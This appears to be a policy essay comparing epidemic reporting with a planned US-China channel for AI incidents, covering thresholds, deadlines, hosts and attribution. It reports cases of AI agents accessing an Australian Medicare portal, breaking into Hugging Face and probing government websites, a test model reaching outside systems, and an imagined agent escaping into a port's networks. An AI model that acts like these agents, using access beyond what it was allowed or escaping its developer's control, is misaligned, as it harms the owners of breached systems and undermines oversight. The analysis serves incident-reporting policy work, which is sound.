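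| September 24 | The public | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese | 97 |

OpenAI found the incident only because it was checking its models' earlier behavior after a worse one in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face. It took 29 more days to tell anyone in Australia. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that Albanese criticized this delay and OpenAI's use of an inbox meant for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day, so the email sat there for about 36 hours.

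Albanese described the incident in a speech at the United Nations and complained to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Hollingworth 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). OpenAI apologized on September 28 in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). It also named four agencies whose systems its models had accessed and set up a local taskforce (Stanciuc 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*).

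The prime minister's department (PM&C) then reviewed the government's handling of the case. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* calls the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It also finds that Australia's procedures, which worked well for malicious hacking, did not suit this kind of event. Officials were unsure whether they were dealing with a new type of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant beyond one agency's security.

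Although Australia and the United States are allies and OpenAI eventually volunteered the information, a warning took three months to reach the prime minister's office. Rivals would face the same practical delays on top of any reluctance to share information.

### Companies see the incident first

Doctors are usually the first to notice an outbreak, and they work in a health system that the state runs or regulates. The first to notice an AI incident is often the company that built the model. PM&C's review says that developers have the clearest view of their models' capabilities and behaviour. A government could therefore fail to warn another government because nobody had told it about the incident.

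In April 2003, army hospitals in Beijing kept their SARS cases from the health ministry. The ministry knew it was supposed to collect those numbers, but the US and Chinese governments have not publicly told companies which AI incidents the new channel is for. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, sees the absence of private companies as a gap in the plan (Lim and Kok, 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*).

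Private ownership could also lower L, the loss that follows a report in the reporting rule. A government that reports a company's accident can blame the company, whereas a health ministry that reports an outbreak late is admitting its own failure. Albanese directed his anger at OpenAI, not at Washington.

Washington would be less willing to separate a Chinese company from the Chinese state after an AI incident than after an outbreak. On September 8, 2026, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models by training on their output. They said the Chinese government probably knew about the campaigns. China called the charge groundless.

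### What companies must report at home

A government can pass on only what it knows, so the channel depends on domestic reporting rules. Both countries have such rules, but most were written for other purposes.

California has the clearest American rule on reporting AI incidents. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, gives large developers less time to report.

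Federal arrangements rely more on cooperation. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, has agreements with the leading American AI companies to test models before release. In its AI Action Plan, the administration directs CAISI to set standards for responding to AI incidents. Neither arrangement requires companies to report incidents by a deadline. A 2022 federal law on critical infrastructure does set a deadline for reporting cyberattacks, but it applies to the organization that was attacked, under rules that the government's cybersecurity agency must write.

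China's 2025 National Emergency Response Plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes, cyberattacks and epidemics, according to Karson and Koh in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*. The listing requires officials to prepare for AI incidents but does not specify what companies must report. Separate rules on cybersecurity incidents, which took effect in November 2025, set reporting deadlines. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) notes that all three of China's regulations on AI systems require some form of incident reporting, and suggests that American officials could learn from how these requirements work in practice.

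| Rule | Who must report | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's AI law | Developers of the largest models | Death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model that deceives its developer in a way that clearly raises such a risk | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's AI law, from January 2027 | Large developers | A safety incident, as the law defines it | 72 hours |
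| US law on critical infrastructure | The attacked organization | A substantial cyber incident | 72 hours |
| China's cybersecurity incident rules | The operator of the affected network | A "relatively major" incident, such as a leak of more than a million people's data | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others |

Probably none of these rules would have covered the Medicare case. Nobody died or was hurt, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California. If a report had been required, it would have been due on August 27, two weeks before OpenAI emailed Services Australia, but it would have gone to California, not Australia. The deadline would also have been counted from discovery, leaving out the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the incident.

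China's deadlines for reporting incidents are far shorter than California's, but they apply to whoever runs the damaged network. They would therefore not clearly cover a Chinese company whose model had broken into a computer system abroad, which is the event the United States would most want to hear about.

Australia may soon go further. In November 2026 its government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations, including one to consider requiring AI incidents to be reported within a fixed time. It has not yet imposed this requirement or set a start date, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026).

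### An incident can stay invisible

A government that hides an epidemic has to silence patients, families, doctors and travelers. An AI incident may leave only records on a few computers, and the victim may not notice it. In January 2026, a model that Anthropic was testing reached outside systems, and the company did not discover this until August, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

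This lowers p, the chance of discovery. With the same illustrative numbers as before (a loss of 10, help worth 2 and a penalty of 5), a government reports only if

p > (10 − 2) ÷ (10 + 5) ≈ 0.53.

p will usually pass that mark within weeks for an epidemic in a large city, but it may never do so for an intrusion visible only in the developer's records.

Outsiders can still find some incidents on their own. In September 2026 the research lab Transluce came across data on the open web about what OpenAI's agents had done on US government sites, and brought it to the company. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that Transluce also found that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website. Transluce did for AI roughly what the email list ProMED did for SARS, but it had to know where to look,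 because there are no sick patients to prompt a search.

### A warning can help a rival

Sharing the genetic sequence of a virus helps every country that receives it and does the sender little harm, but a full account of an AI incident may reveal to a rival what the sender's best model can do, which safeguards failed, and which weakness in other people's computers has not been fixed.

RAND shows that even safety work can strengthen a competitor. For example, a test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks can also be used to train a model to do so. RAND compares this with permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization. The United States shared that technology with the Soviet Union but withheld it from Pakistan, partly because it feared that better control would encourage Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness.

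One objection is that China's researchers will make most of the same discoveries anyway. RAND partly accepts this but thinks a lead of even a few months could matter if progress speeds up. It concludes that incident reporting is a safer subject than joint technical work. This is true of reporting procedures but less so of the reports themselves, because a warning that omits everything sensitive may be too vague for the other side to protect itself. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with small technical exchanges that reveal no sensitive details, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

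### AI is what the two countries are competing for

Both governments want better AI, whereas neither wants a dangerous virus to spread. Officials in Washington and Beijing see leadership in AI as a source of wealth and military strength, so they may judge any safety proposal by whether it slows their own side. In an essay days before the September talks, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown on safety grounds but also wrote that a Chinese lead in AI would pose "grave danger" to the United States and the world.

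The flu disputes had a mild version of this problem, because virus samples had commercial value for vaccine makers. But the samples were a minor issue between the US and China, while AI is central to their rivalry. Honestly reporting an accident could also strengthen domestic calls to restrict the company that had it, while its foreign competitors carried on.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS is more hopeful. He told Lim and Kok that a notification system does not require strategic trust, only that both countries acknowledge they share certain vulnerabilities. Sun is right that the two governments can set up a channel without trust, but using it is harder, because the sender has to believe that the other government will not use the information against it.

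### Hours instead of weeks

In the first weeks of COVID-19, a seven-day delay let the outbreak grow three- or fourfold. An AI incident can be over in less than a week. The agent's access to the Medicare portal took place within about an hour, and no warning between governments could have prevented it.

Speed matters more when an incident spreads. Karson and Koh, who work on AI policy at the think tank IAPS, give the examples of stolen weights circulating worldwide and a compromised AI system attacking infrastructure in several countries. Existing phone lines between Washington and Beijing are too slow for such incidents. The military one, the Defense Telephone Link, requires 48 hours' notice for a call. Calls on the hotline between the two capitals also went unanswered after American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after a midair collision near the island of Hainan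 in 2001.

H7N9 samples were delayed for months because several Chinese ministries had a say. Officials facing an AI incident would not have time for that kind of consultation. Slow communication channels don't explain every delay, though. In the Medicare case, nearly all of the 92 days passed before OpenAI sent its message, so a faster channel would have saved little time.

### Who did it, and did they mean to?

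An epidemic can begin without anyone being at fault. Officials may handle it badly or allow a dangerous market to operate, but the virus itself can come from an animal. An AI incident never has a comparable innocent explanation, because people trained the model and ran it.

This affects how soon people assign blame. In 2020, it took months for early patient records to become possible evidence against China as people sought to assign blame. In Australia, this began as soon as the Medicare incident became news. On the day Albanese gave his account of it, he announced a task force to consider possible law enforcement action and new legislation, and a forensic investigation was already under way.

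PM&C's review calls for "meaningful consequences for harmful conduct", so that companies have as strong a reason to be safe as to be fast, and for companies to share information promptly. These aims conflict when the information would expose a company to those consequences. Punishing the accident raises L and makes silence more attractive, while punishing only late or false reports raises C, the penalty for hiding it. The two aims can be partly reconciled, but how much developers disclose will depend partly on whether the accident or the late or false report carries the heavier penalty.

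Someone is always responsible for an AI incident, but investigators may not be able to say who. They have to answer several separate questions, and the answers can point to different countries. The table compares the Medicare case with an imagined one in which criminals download a Chinese model and use it to attack an American hospital.

| Question | Medicare portal | Imagined hospital attack |
|---|---|---|
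| Which model acted? | An OpenAI research model | A Chinese model, perhaps altered after download |
| Who ran it? | OpenAI | Unknown at first, possibly people in a third country |
| Did they intend harm? | No, by OpenAI's account | Yes, but the developer did not |
| Was a government involved? | Nothing suggests it | No, though American officials might suspect it |

OpenAI could answer these questions because it had kept records of what its agents did. No such records exist in the hospital case, because a developer cannot see what happens on other people's computers once it has published a model's weights. As in Wuhan, the party that would be blamed often has the best evidence.

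Investigators already have trouble tracing the activity of AI agents to a developer. Transluce found agents misusing sites belonging to the US Justice and Commerce Departments and to several states, and some of that activity was "not clearly attributable to OpenAI."

Xiao Qian particularly fears that an accident will be mistaken for an attack. This would be an easy mistake, because the two can look identical to the victim. Services Australia's staff spent days establishing that their portal had a real weakness, even though they had an email from OpenAI explaining what had happened. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory had entered an American government system the same way and nobody had sent an explanation, US officials would very likely have suspected Chinese intelligence. According to EconoTimes's summary of his argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns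 that the US and China have no shared criteria for when to give notice or how to respond, so either could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

This danger also gives a government a reason to send a warning, because its rival might otherwise retaliate. Suppose it raises the penalty for silence in the earlier example from 5 to 30. The government then reports whenever

p > (10 − 2) ÷ (10 + 30) = 0.2.

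These invented numbers illustrate how fear of retaliation could outweigh a low chance of discovery. This can happen only if the damage is visible and points to the country responsible.

The other government still has to believe the warning, and a state that had launched a real attack could also call it an accident. The sender could prove its good faith by showing records of what the model was doing, but those records could reveal too much to a rival. Karson and Koh would keep attribution out of the channel, limit it to technical facts, and handle clearly hostile acts elsewhere. Officials could then send a message without accepting guilt. In the first hours, however, officials may not know whether an act is hostile, and the receiving government will form its own view of who is responsible even if the channel excludes attribution.

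### What makes an AI warning easier

Dangerous viruses can emerge in almost any country, so WHO needs nearly every government to take part. Most developers of the strongest AI models are in the United States or China, so an agreement between those two countries could cover much of the danger from AI, though no two-country agreement could do the same for disease. Karson and Koh recommend a channel between just the United States and China, partly because of where the developers are and partly because fewer participants bring fewer competing agendas.

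Each country is also both a likely source and a likely victim of AI incidents. Karson and Koh argue that if both governments feel roughly equally at risk, neither has much to gain by making the channel conditional on other demands. They see signs of this in Washington's response to Anthropic's Mythos and in Xi's repeated calls for early warning of technological risks. But China has used such channels as leverage before, and a country that thinks its models lag may worry more about falling further behind than about those models escaping.

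A warning about an AI incident also requires no physical sample, so it avoids the kind of export approvals that delayed shipments of China's H7N9 viruses while their genetic sequences went abroad. The closest equivalent of a virus sample is the model itself, and one government can warn another that a model has escaped, or that criminals have stolen one, without handing over a copy.

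## What outbreak reporting suggests for an AI incident channel

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI incident channel but have published no rules for it. Researchers and former officials have drafted some, mostly by borrowing from arms control. Outbreak reporting is a useful check on these drafts because officials have both followed and ignored its rules in real emergencies.

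### The proposals

The most detailed plan comes from Karson Elmgren and Clarissa Koh of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. Their channel would include only the United States and China, which would voluntarily share technical facts about common dangers such as malfunctions, loss of control and theft by criminals. Elmgren and Koh define an AI incident as a distinct event that endangers life or property and needs an urgent, large-scale response, so a gradual decline in a model's performance would not count. Civilian agencies would run the channel and use it for ordinary exchanges in quiet periods, so that it still works in a crisis.

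Three tiers of rules would govern when and how officials use the channel. The tiers draw on distinctions the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presented at a government workshop. In NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), the forum describes information sharing as a continuous exchange for learning and prevention, and incident reporting as a formal notice to a government body. It treats incident response separately.

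In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a wider plan, a standing dialogue in which the two countries would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedure and review incidents afterward. They want military as well as civilian subgroups, and their model is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. Karson and Koh would keep the channel out of military hands, because political shocks are especially likely to disrupt military ties. The maritime talks partly support both views. They have lasted more than two decades, but Beijing canceled them in August 2022 along with other military meetings, and they resumed only in 2024.

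MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, propose a more modest first step in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. They want technical experts to compare methods for a short list of risks, without bargaining. In July they thought a crisis mechanism with agreed red lines was too much to hope for in the next round, though each side might promise to call the other about something urgent. Two months later the governments agreed to a channel, sooner than MacCarthy and Schonander had expected.

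Kyle Chan was asking for an emergency hotline before the May summit. In Hass and Chan, *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, he also proposes that the two countries exchange examples of attempted misuse, including the prompts and the types of attacker. By October he was suggesting "selective sharing" of limited, partly public information about incidents, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

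Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, would build on Cold War precedents, namely the 1963 line between Washington and Moscow and a 1971 agreement that covered nuclear accidents. Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, objects that nuclear weapons belong to a handful of states, which keep them in known places and control them through a chain of command. AI models are more widely spread. By September 2026, Chinese models handled most of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers around the world can use many companies' models. An incident could therefore begin with a user unknown to either government, as an outbreak can begin in a village clinic.

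### Who should run the channel

Yang writes that, by several accounts, the channel for now amounts to an open line between Treasury Secretary Bessent and China's vice premier He Lifeng. An unsigned memo, *Proposing A Bilateral U.S.-China Frontier AI Incident Reporting System*, would instead assign incident reporting to two technical bodies, the US AI Safety Institute (now CAISI) and the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA). RAND observed in January 2025 that China had no official equivalent of the American institute. CnAISDA has since become the closest equivalent, and *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) calls its arrival pivotal for China's governance of advanced AI.

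| Plan | American host | Chinese host | Likely weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current arrangement, according to Yang | Treasury secretary | Vice premier | Authority without standing technical staff |
| The unsigned memo | CAISI | CnAISDA | Expertise without clear authority to send |
| Karson and Koh | State Department, with CAISI | Foreign ministry, with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), or CAC in the lead | Two offices on each side may have to agree first |
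| Godek and Elmgren | A coordinating group over civilian and military subgroups | The same | The military half is exposed to political shocks |

The missing H7N9 samples are the best guide, because China CDC's good relations with the US CDC did not help once another office had to approve each shipment. CnAISDA could likewise understand an incident but be unable to tell anyone abroad about it. The line between Bessent and He has the opposite problem, since both men can speak for their governments but would need someone else to explain what a warning meant.

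On this evidence, CAC looks like a better Chinese host than the foreign ministry. It regulates AI companies and is close to senior leaders, and Karson and Koh think it could pass a warning to technical staff without first sending it up the political chain. The foreign ministry has more experience of such talks but lacks CAC's AI expertise. On the American side, the State Department already hosts a center that exchanges notices about nuclear weapons, and CAISI knows the AI companies. Whichever offices they choose, the two governments would have to authorize named officials in advance to send a first message without asking other ministries.

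### A threshold and a deadline

Without a written threshold, a government could stay silent about an AI incident without breaking any rule, as China did with SARS. The memo proposes that governments report incidents that kill or seriously harm more than one person, cost more than $200,000, or seriously breach or disrupt critical infrastructure for over an hour. Numerical thresholds are easy to check, but these measure damage that has already happened.

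The framework in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) has eight criteria, and three kinds of event trigger an international alarm before anyone confirms harm: a model that helps with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the theft of model weights, and loss of control by the developer. The idea comes from the short list of diseases that governments must always report to WHO. Raising the alarm this early makes sense when there is little time to act, when severe and irreversible harm is likely, and when no single party can see both the danger and the damage. For example, a developer may detect the theft of its weights but never learn what the thief did with them.

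They tried the framework on ten documented incidents. It classified five as needing international coordination, two as needing a lesser alert and three as needing neither. It worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear link to an AI system. The test was small, the team chose the incidents itself, and other assessors might have classified some of them differently. But the test exposed a gap in existing law. California requires companies to report stolen model weights only if the theft causes death or injury, although *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks*, from the Geneva security institute GCSP, lists stolen weights among the events that companies must report there.

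The 24-hour deadline in the health rules starts only when officials finish assessing the event, a weakness worth avoiding. The memo's 48-hour deadline would start at the incident itself. Nobody could have met it in the Medicare case, because OpenAI took 54 days to notice what its agent had done.

Two linked deadlines would work better. A developer would have 24 hours from its first credible sign of an incident to tell its own government, which would then have 24 hours to tell the other government. Developers would also have to search their records at fixed intervals, because neither deadline starts until a developer finds such a sign.

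### Contact in quiet periods

According to RAND, the United States succeeded in sharing locks for nuclear weapons with the Soviet Union partly because experts from the two countries had dealt with each other before. A lack of earlier contact hindered sharing with China and Pakistan, although circumstances tended to favor it there too. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) likewise argue in *Before the first AI crisis*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking.

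Earlier contact between US and Chinese staff sped up their joint Ebola work, but it gave Redfield no good way to use Gao's private warning in January 2020. Technical staff should therefore get to know one another and also practice sending the formal message.

The two countries also need to agree on what their terms mean. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, warns that Chinese and American officials can both endorse "secure and controllable" AI but mean different things by it, such as protecting users or protecting a domestic industry. Reviewing old incidents together and deciding which ones should have led to a warning would be an easy way to find such differences.

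### Facts before blame

Chan thinks a hotline could help clarify attribution, but Karson and Koh would bar the subject. Experience with outbreaks mostly supports Karson and Koh. Governments must report a dangerous disease whether its source is natural or deliberate, and China could report H7N9 before anyone knew where patients had caught it. The dispute over COVID-19's origin showed how blame can keep data hidden. Gomez and colleagues similarly left intent out of their framework because officials rarely know it at the start and don't need it to decide whether to raise an alarm.

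Still, a government that finds an intruder in its networks needs to know immediately whose system it is. The sender usually knows this and can state it as a fact, leaving why it happened and who is liable to a later inquiry, as air-accident investigators do.

Fear of punishment is harder to remove. The Omicron travel bans showed that a promise to spare a country that reports is hard to believe. A confidential first message would make such a promise easier to keep, because the public would not hear of the incident at once. The memo also recommends confidentiality. But secrecy keeps other victims uninformed, and a private note to Washington about SARS would not have helped Hong Kong's hospitals. Confidentiality should therefore expire after a few days, or as soon as a third country is in danger. Regulators could also promise companies lighter penalties for prompt reports, provided the promise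 is written into law.

### Detection from outside, and something in return

WHO can ask a government about a rumored outbreak. An AI channel needs the same function, so that either country can ask whether a suspicious AI agent it has spotted belongs to a company in the other.

The two countries would start with unequal public information about each other's AI incidents. *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025), by the American Security Project, a Washington think tank, reviewed thirty AI companies. It found that 60 percent of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information about new risks from their products. The review covered only what companies published, and Chinese companies may tell their government much more. But Beijing can learn about American incidents from company websites, while Washington would have to rely on the channel or on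 spying to learn about Chinese ones.

Whoever reports an incident must also get something in return, as the meningitis vaccine and Indonesia's flu samples showed. For AI, the obvious reward is help with defense, but access to the best American models is out of reach. According to MacCarthy and Schonander, Anthropic turned down a Chinese think tank that asked to use Mythos, and no Chinese institution took part when the company launched a project that uses the model to fix software flaws.

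A smaller reward may be possible. Kimmel asked seven former US officials with experience of China talks, and six people involved in unofficial AI talks, to rate twelve topics. The former officials gave only two better than even odds of progress: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to fix security flaws in open-source software. The sample is small, and all thirteen people came from one diplomat's contacts. Still, the second topic suits a channel well because both countries run the same software. It is also poor leverage, because an American government that withheld news of a flaw from China would often leave American computers exposed too.

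### Two invented incidents

The decision chart in Annex 2 of the health regulations has four questions, and a government must report an event if the answer to at least two is yes. The first three carry over to AI with small changes. The fourth is about travel and trade restrictions, and the nearest equivalent for AI is the risk that another government will mistake the event for an attack.

In the first hypothetical case, thieves copy the weights of an unreleased American model that is very good at finding software flaws. The company notices two days later, and nobody has yet used the copy. In the second, an agent that a Chinese company is testing escapes and enters the networks of an American port operator and two universities. The company stops it after nine hours.

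| Question | Stolen weights | Agent in foreign networks |
|---|---|---|
| Could the event cause serious harm, even if nobody has confirmed any? | Yes | Arguable, because of the port |
| Did it surprise the developer or defeat a safeguard? | Yes | Yes |
| Has it crossed a border, or could it? | Yes, since anyone can copy the file | Yes |
| Might another government take it for a deliberate attack? | Arguable | Yes, since it looks like espionage |

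Both cases pass, with at least three questions answered yes in each. The memo's thresholds would not cover the theft, and would cover the agent only because one of its targets was a port.

The test errs toward too many warnings. Of the 16 possible combinations of answers to its four questions, 11 contain two or more yeses. As agents become common, nearly every stray one will get a yes on the second and third questions, as the agent in the Medicare case would have. Requiring three yeses would cut the 11 combinations to five. Officials could send an urgent message at three yeses and save cases with two for the next routine exchange, which would give each tier a definite use.

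For the agent, the first message might read:

> A company in China has found that an AI agent it was testing entered computers outside the company's control. Three of the affected networks are in the United States. We have attached their addresses and the times of entry. The company stopped the agent at 07:15 UTC today. It does not yet know whether the agent copied data or left software behind. We will write again within 24 hours, and an engineer is available at the number below.

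The message includes where the victims should look and what is still unknown. It omits the model's name and abilities, the safeguard that failed, any apology and any guess at the cause. It also omits any claim that the Chinese state was uninvolved. American officials couldn't check that in the first hours, so it is better for leaders to make that claim to each other.

A warning about the theft would be much harder to write. To be useful, it would have to say roughly what the model can do and how to recognize a copy. That would tell a rival that a valuable American model has been stolen and help the rival find it, so Washington would probably stay silent until the weights appeared in public or somebody used them in an attack. Outbreak reports rarely carry this risk, because few governments that hear of a SARS case want the virus for themselves. A channel is likely to work better for runaway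 agents, where the sender wants to avoid retaliation, than for stolen weights, even though Gomez and colleagues list theft among the events that should always raise an alarm.

### Calls that nobody answered

The United States and China have had a hotline between their capitals since 1998 and a military one, the Defense Telephone Link, since 2008. The public record of both is poor.

| Year | Event | What happened |
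|---|---|---|
| 1999 | American aircraft bombed China's embassy in Belgrade | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2001 | American and Chinese military planes collided near Hainan | Calls on the hotline went unanswered |
| 2020 | China feared a surprise American attack | The top US general reportedly reassured his counterpart over the military line |
| 2022 | The speaker of the US House visited Taiwan | China left the military line dormant and canceled related talks |
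| 2023 | A Chinese balloon flew over the United States | The Chinese military did not connect the US defense secretary's call |

Failures are more likely than successes to become public, and Ruhl notes that most such exchanges are classified. Even so, the one reported success came when China was the side that wanted reassurance. Supporters of an AI channel can answer that these were telephone calls between leaders or soldiers during a political quarrel. A written alert between civilian engineers arrives even if no one answers the phone, and a line used every week is harder to ignore than one used only in a crisis.

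This answer covers warnings but not requests. If the runaway agent were still running on servers in China, American officials would need someone there to shut it down, and an unread message would help no more than an unanswered call. Redfield's offers of help in January 2020 also got no known reply.

### Harmless news, false warnings and prying

Governments may use a voluntary channel mostly to send news that does them no harm. China kept posting H7N9 sequences while withholding the viruses, and both governments could do something similar with AI. Gomez and colleagues argue for mandatory rules because developers see the early signs of most incidents and have the least reason to report them. Karson and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is underdeveloped but would start building a channel anyway, because that takes time. Harmless messages at least keep the channel working, but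 under a voluntary system a government that stays silent has broken no promise. The health regulations carry no penalties either, but their 24-hour limit shows when a government is late. A published target time for AI warnings would allow the same check without a treaty.

Warnings can also be false. Some will be honest mistakes, which can still be useful. In December 2019, a laboratory report that wrongly identified SARS alerted Wuhan's doctors to a real danger. But overreacting can do harm, as the American swine flu scare of 1976 showed. Lies, such as claiming that an attack was an accident, are the greater worry.

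Suppose American officials think there is a 30 percent chance that an intrusion from China was deliberate. Suppose also that Beijing would send a warning after 60 percent of real accidents, and a false one after 20 percent of attacks. Once a warning arrives, the chance that the intrusion was deliberate is

(0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.6) ≈ 0.13.

If no warning arrives, it is

(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 0.46.

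With these invented numbers, warnings are informative even though some are lies, and silence is more suspicious than it was before the channel existed. The benefit disappears if attackers send false warnings as often as honest senders send true ones. Including addresses and times that the victim can check makes lying riskier, because a liar has to reveal part of the operation.

Either side could also use the channel to gather intelligence. A government that asks "is this agent yours?" reveals that it has detected the agent, and perhaps how. WHO protects its sources by asking on its own behalf, but a channel between two governments has no intermediary. Limiting messages to what a network's owner needs would reduce the problem but not remove it, and American agencies would probably withhold their best detections.

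### A channel instead of limits

Some critics fear that a channel will satisfy politicians who ought to be slowing AI development. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, urges officials to discuss the pace of development in the September talks. *AI Dialogue with China*, from the free-market think tank R Street, by contrast, accepts crisis channels but warns that talks can drift toward enforceable limits, which other countries would use to overtake the United States.

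Events so far fit the first worry better. Trump agreed to the channel while declining new guardrails, and Kimmel notes that both governments may have reasons to talk without acting, such as wanting to look responsible. Outbreak reporting has a similar limitation, since the health regulations cover when governments should report a virus but not how they should run a wildlife market or a laboratory.

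Supporters can reply that a shared record of incidents, which does not exist now, would give both governments better evidence for deciding what to restrict. Godek and Elmgren's review after each incident would be the natural place to compile it. But the confidentiality that encourages governments to send warnings would also keep the record from legislators and the public, who would have to demand the restrictions.
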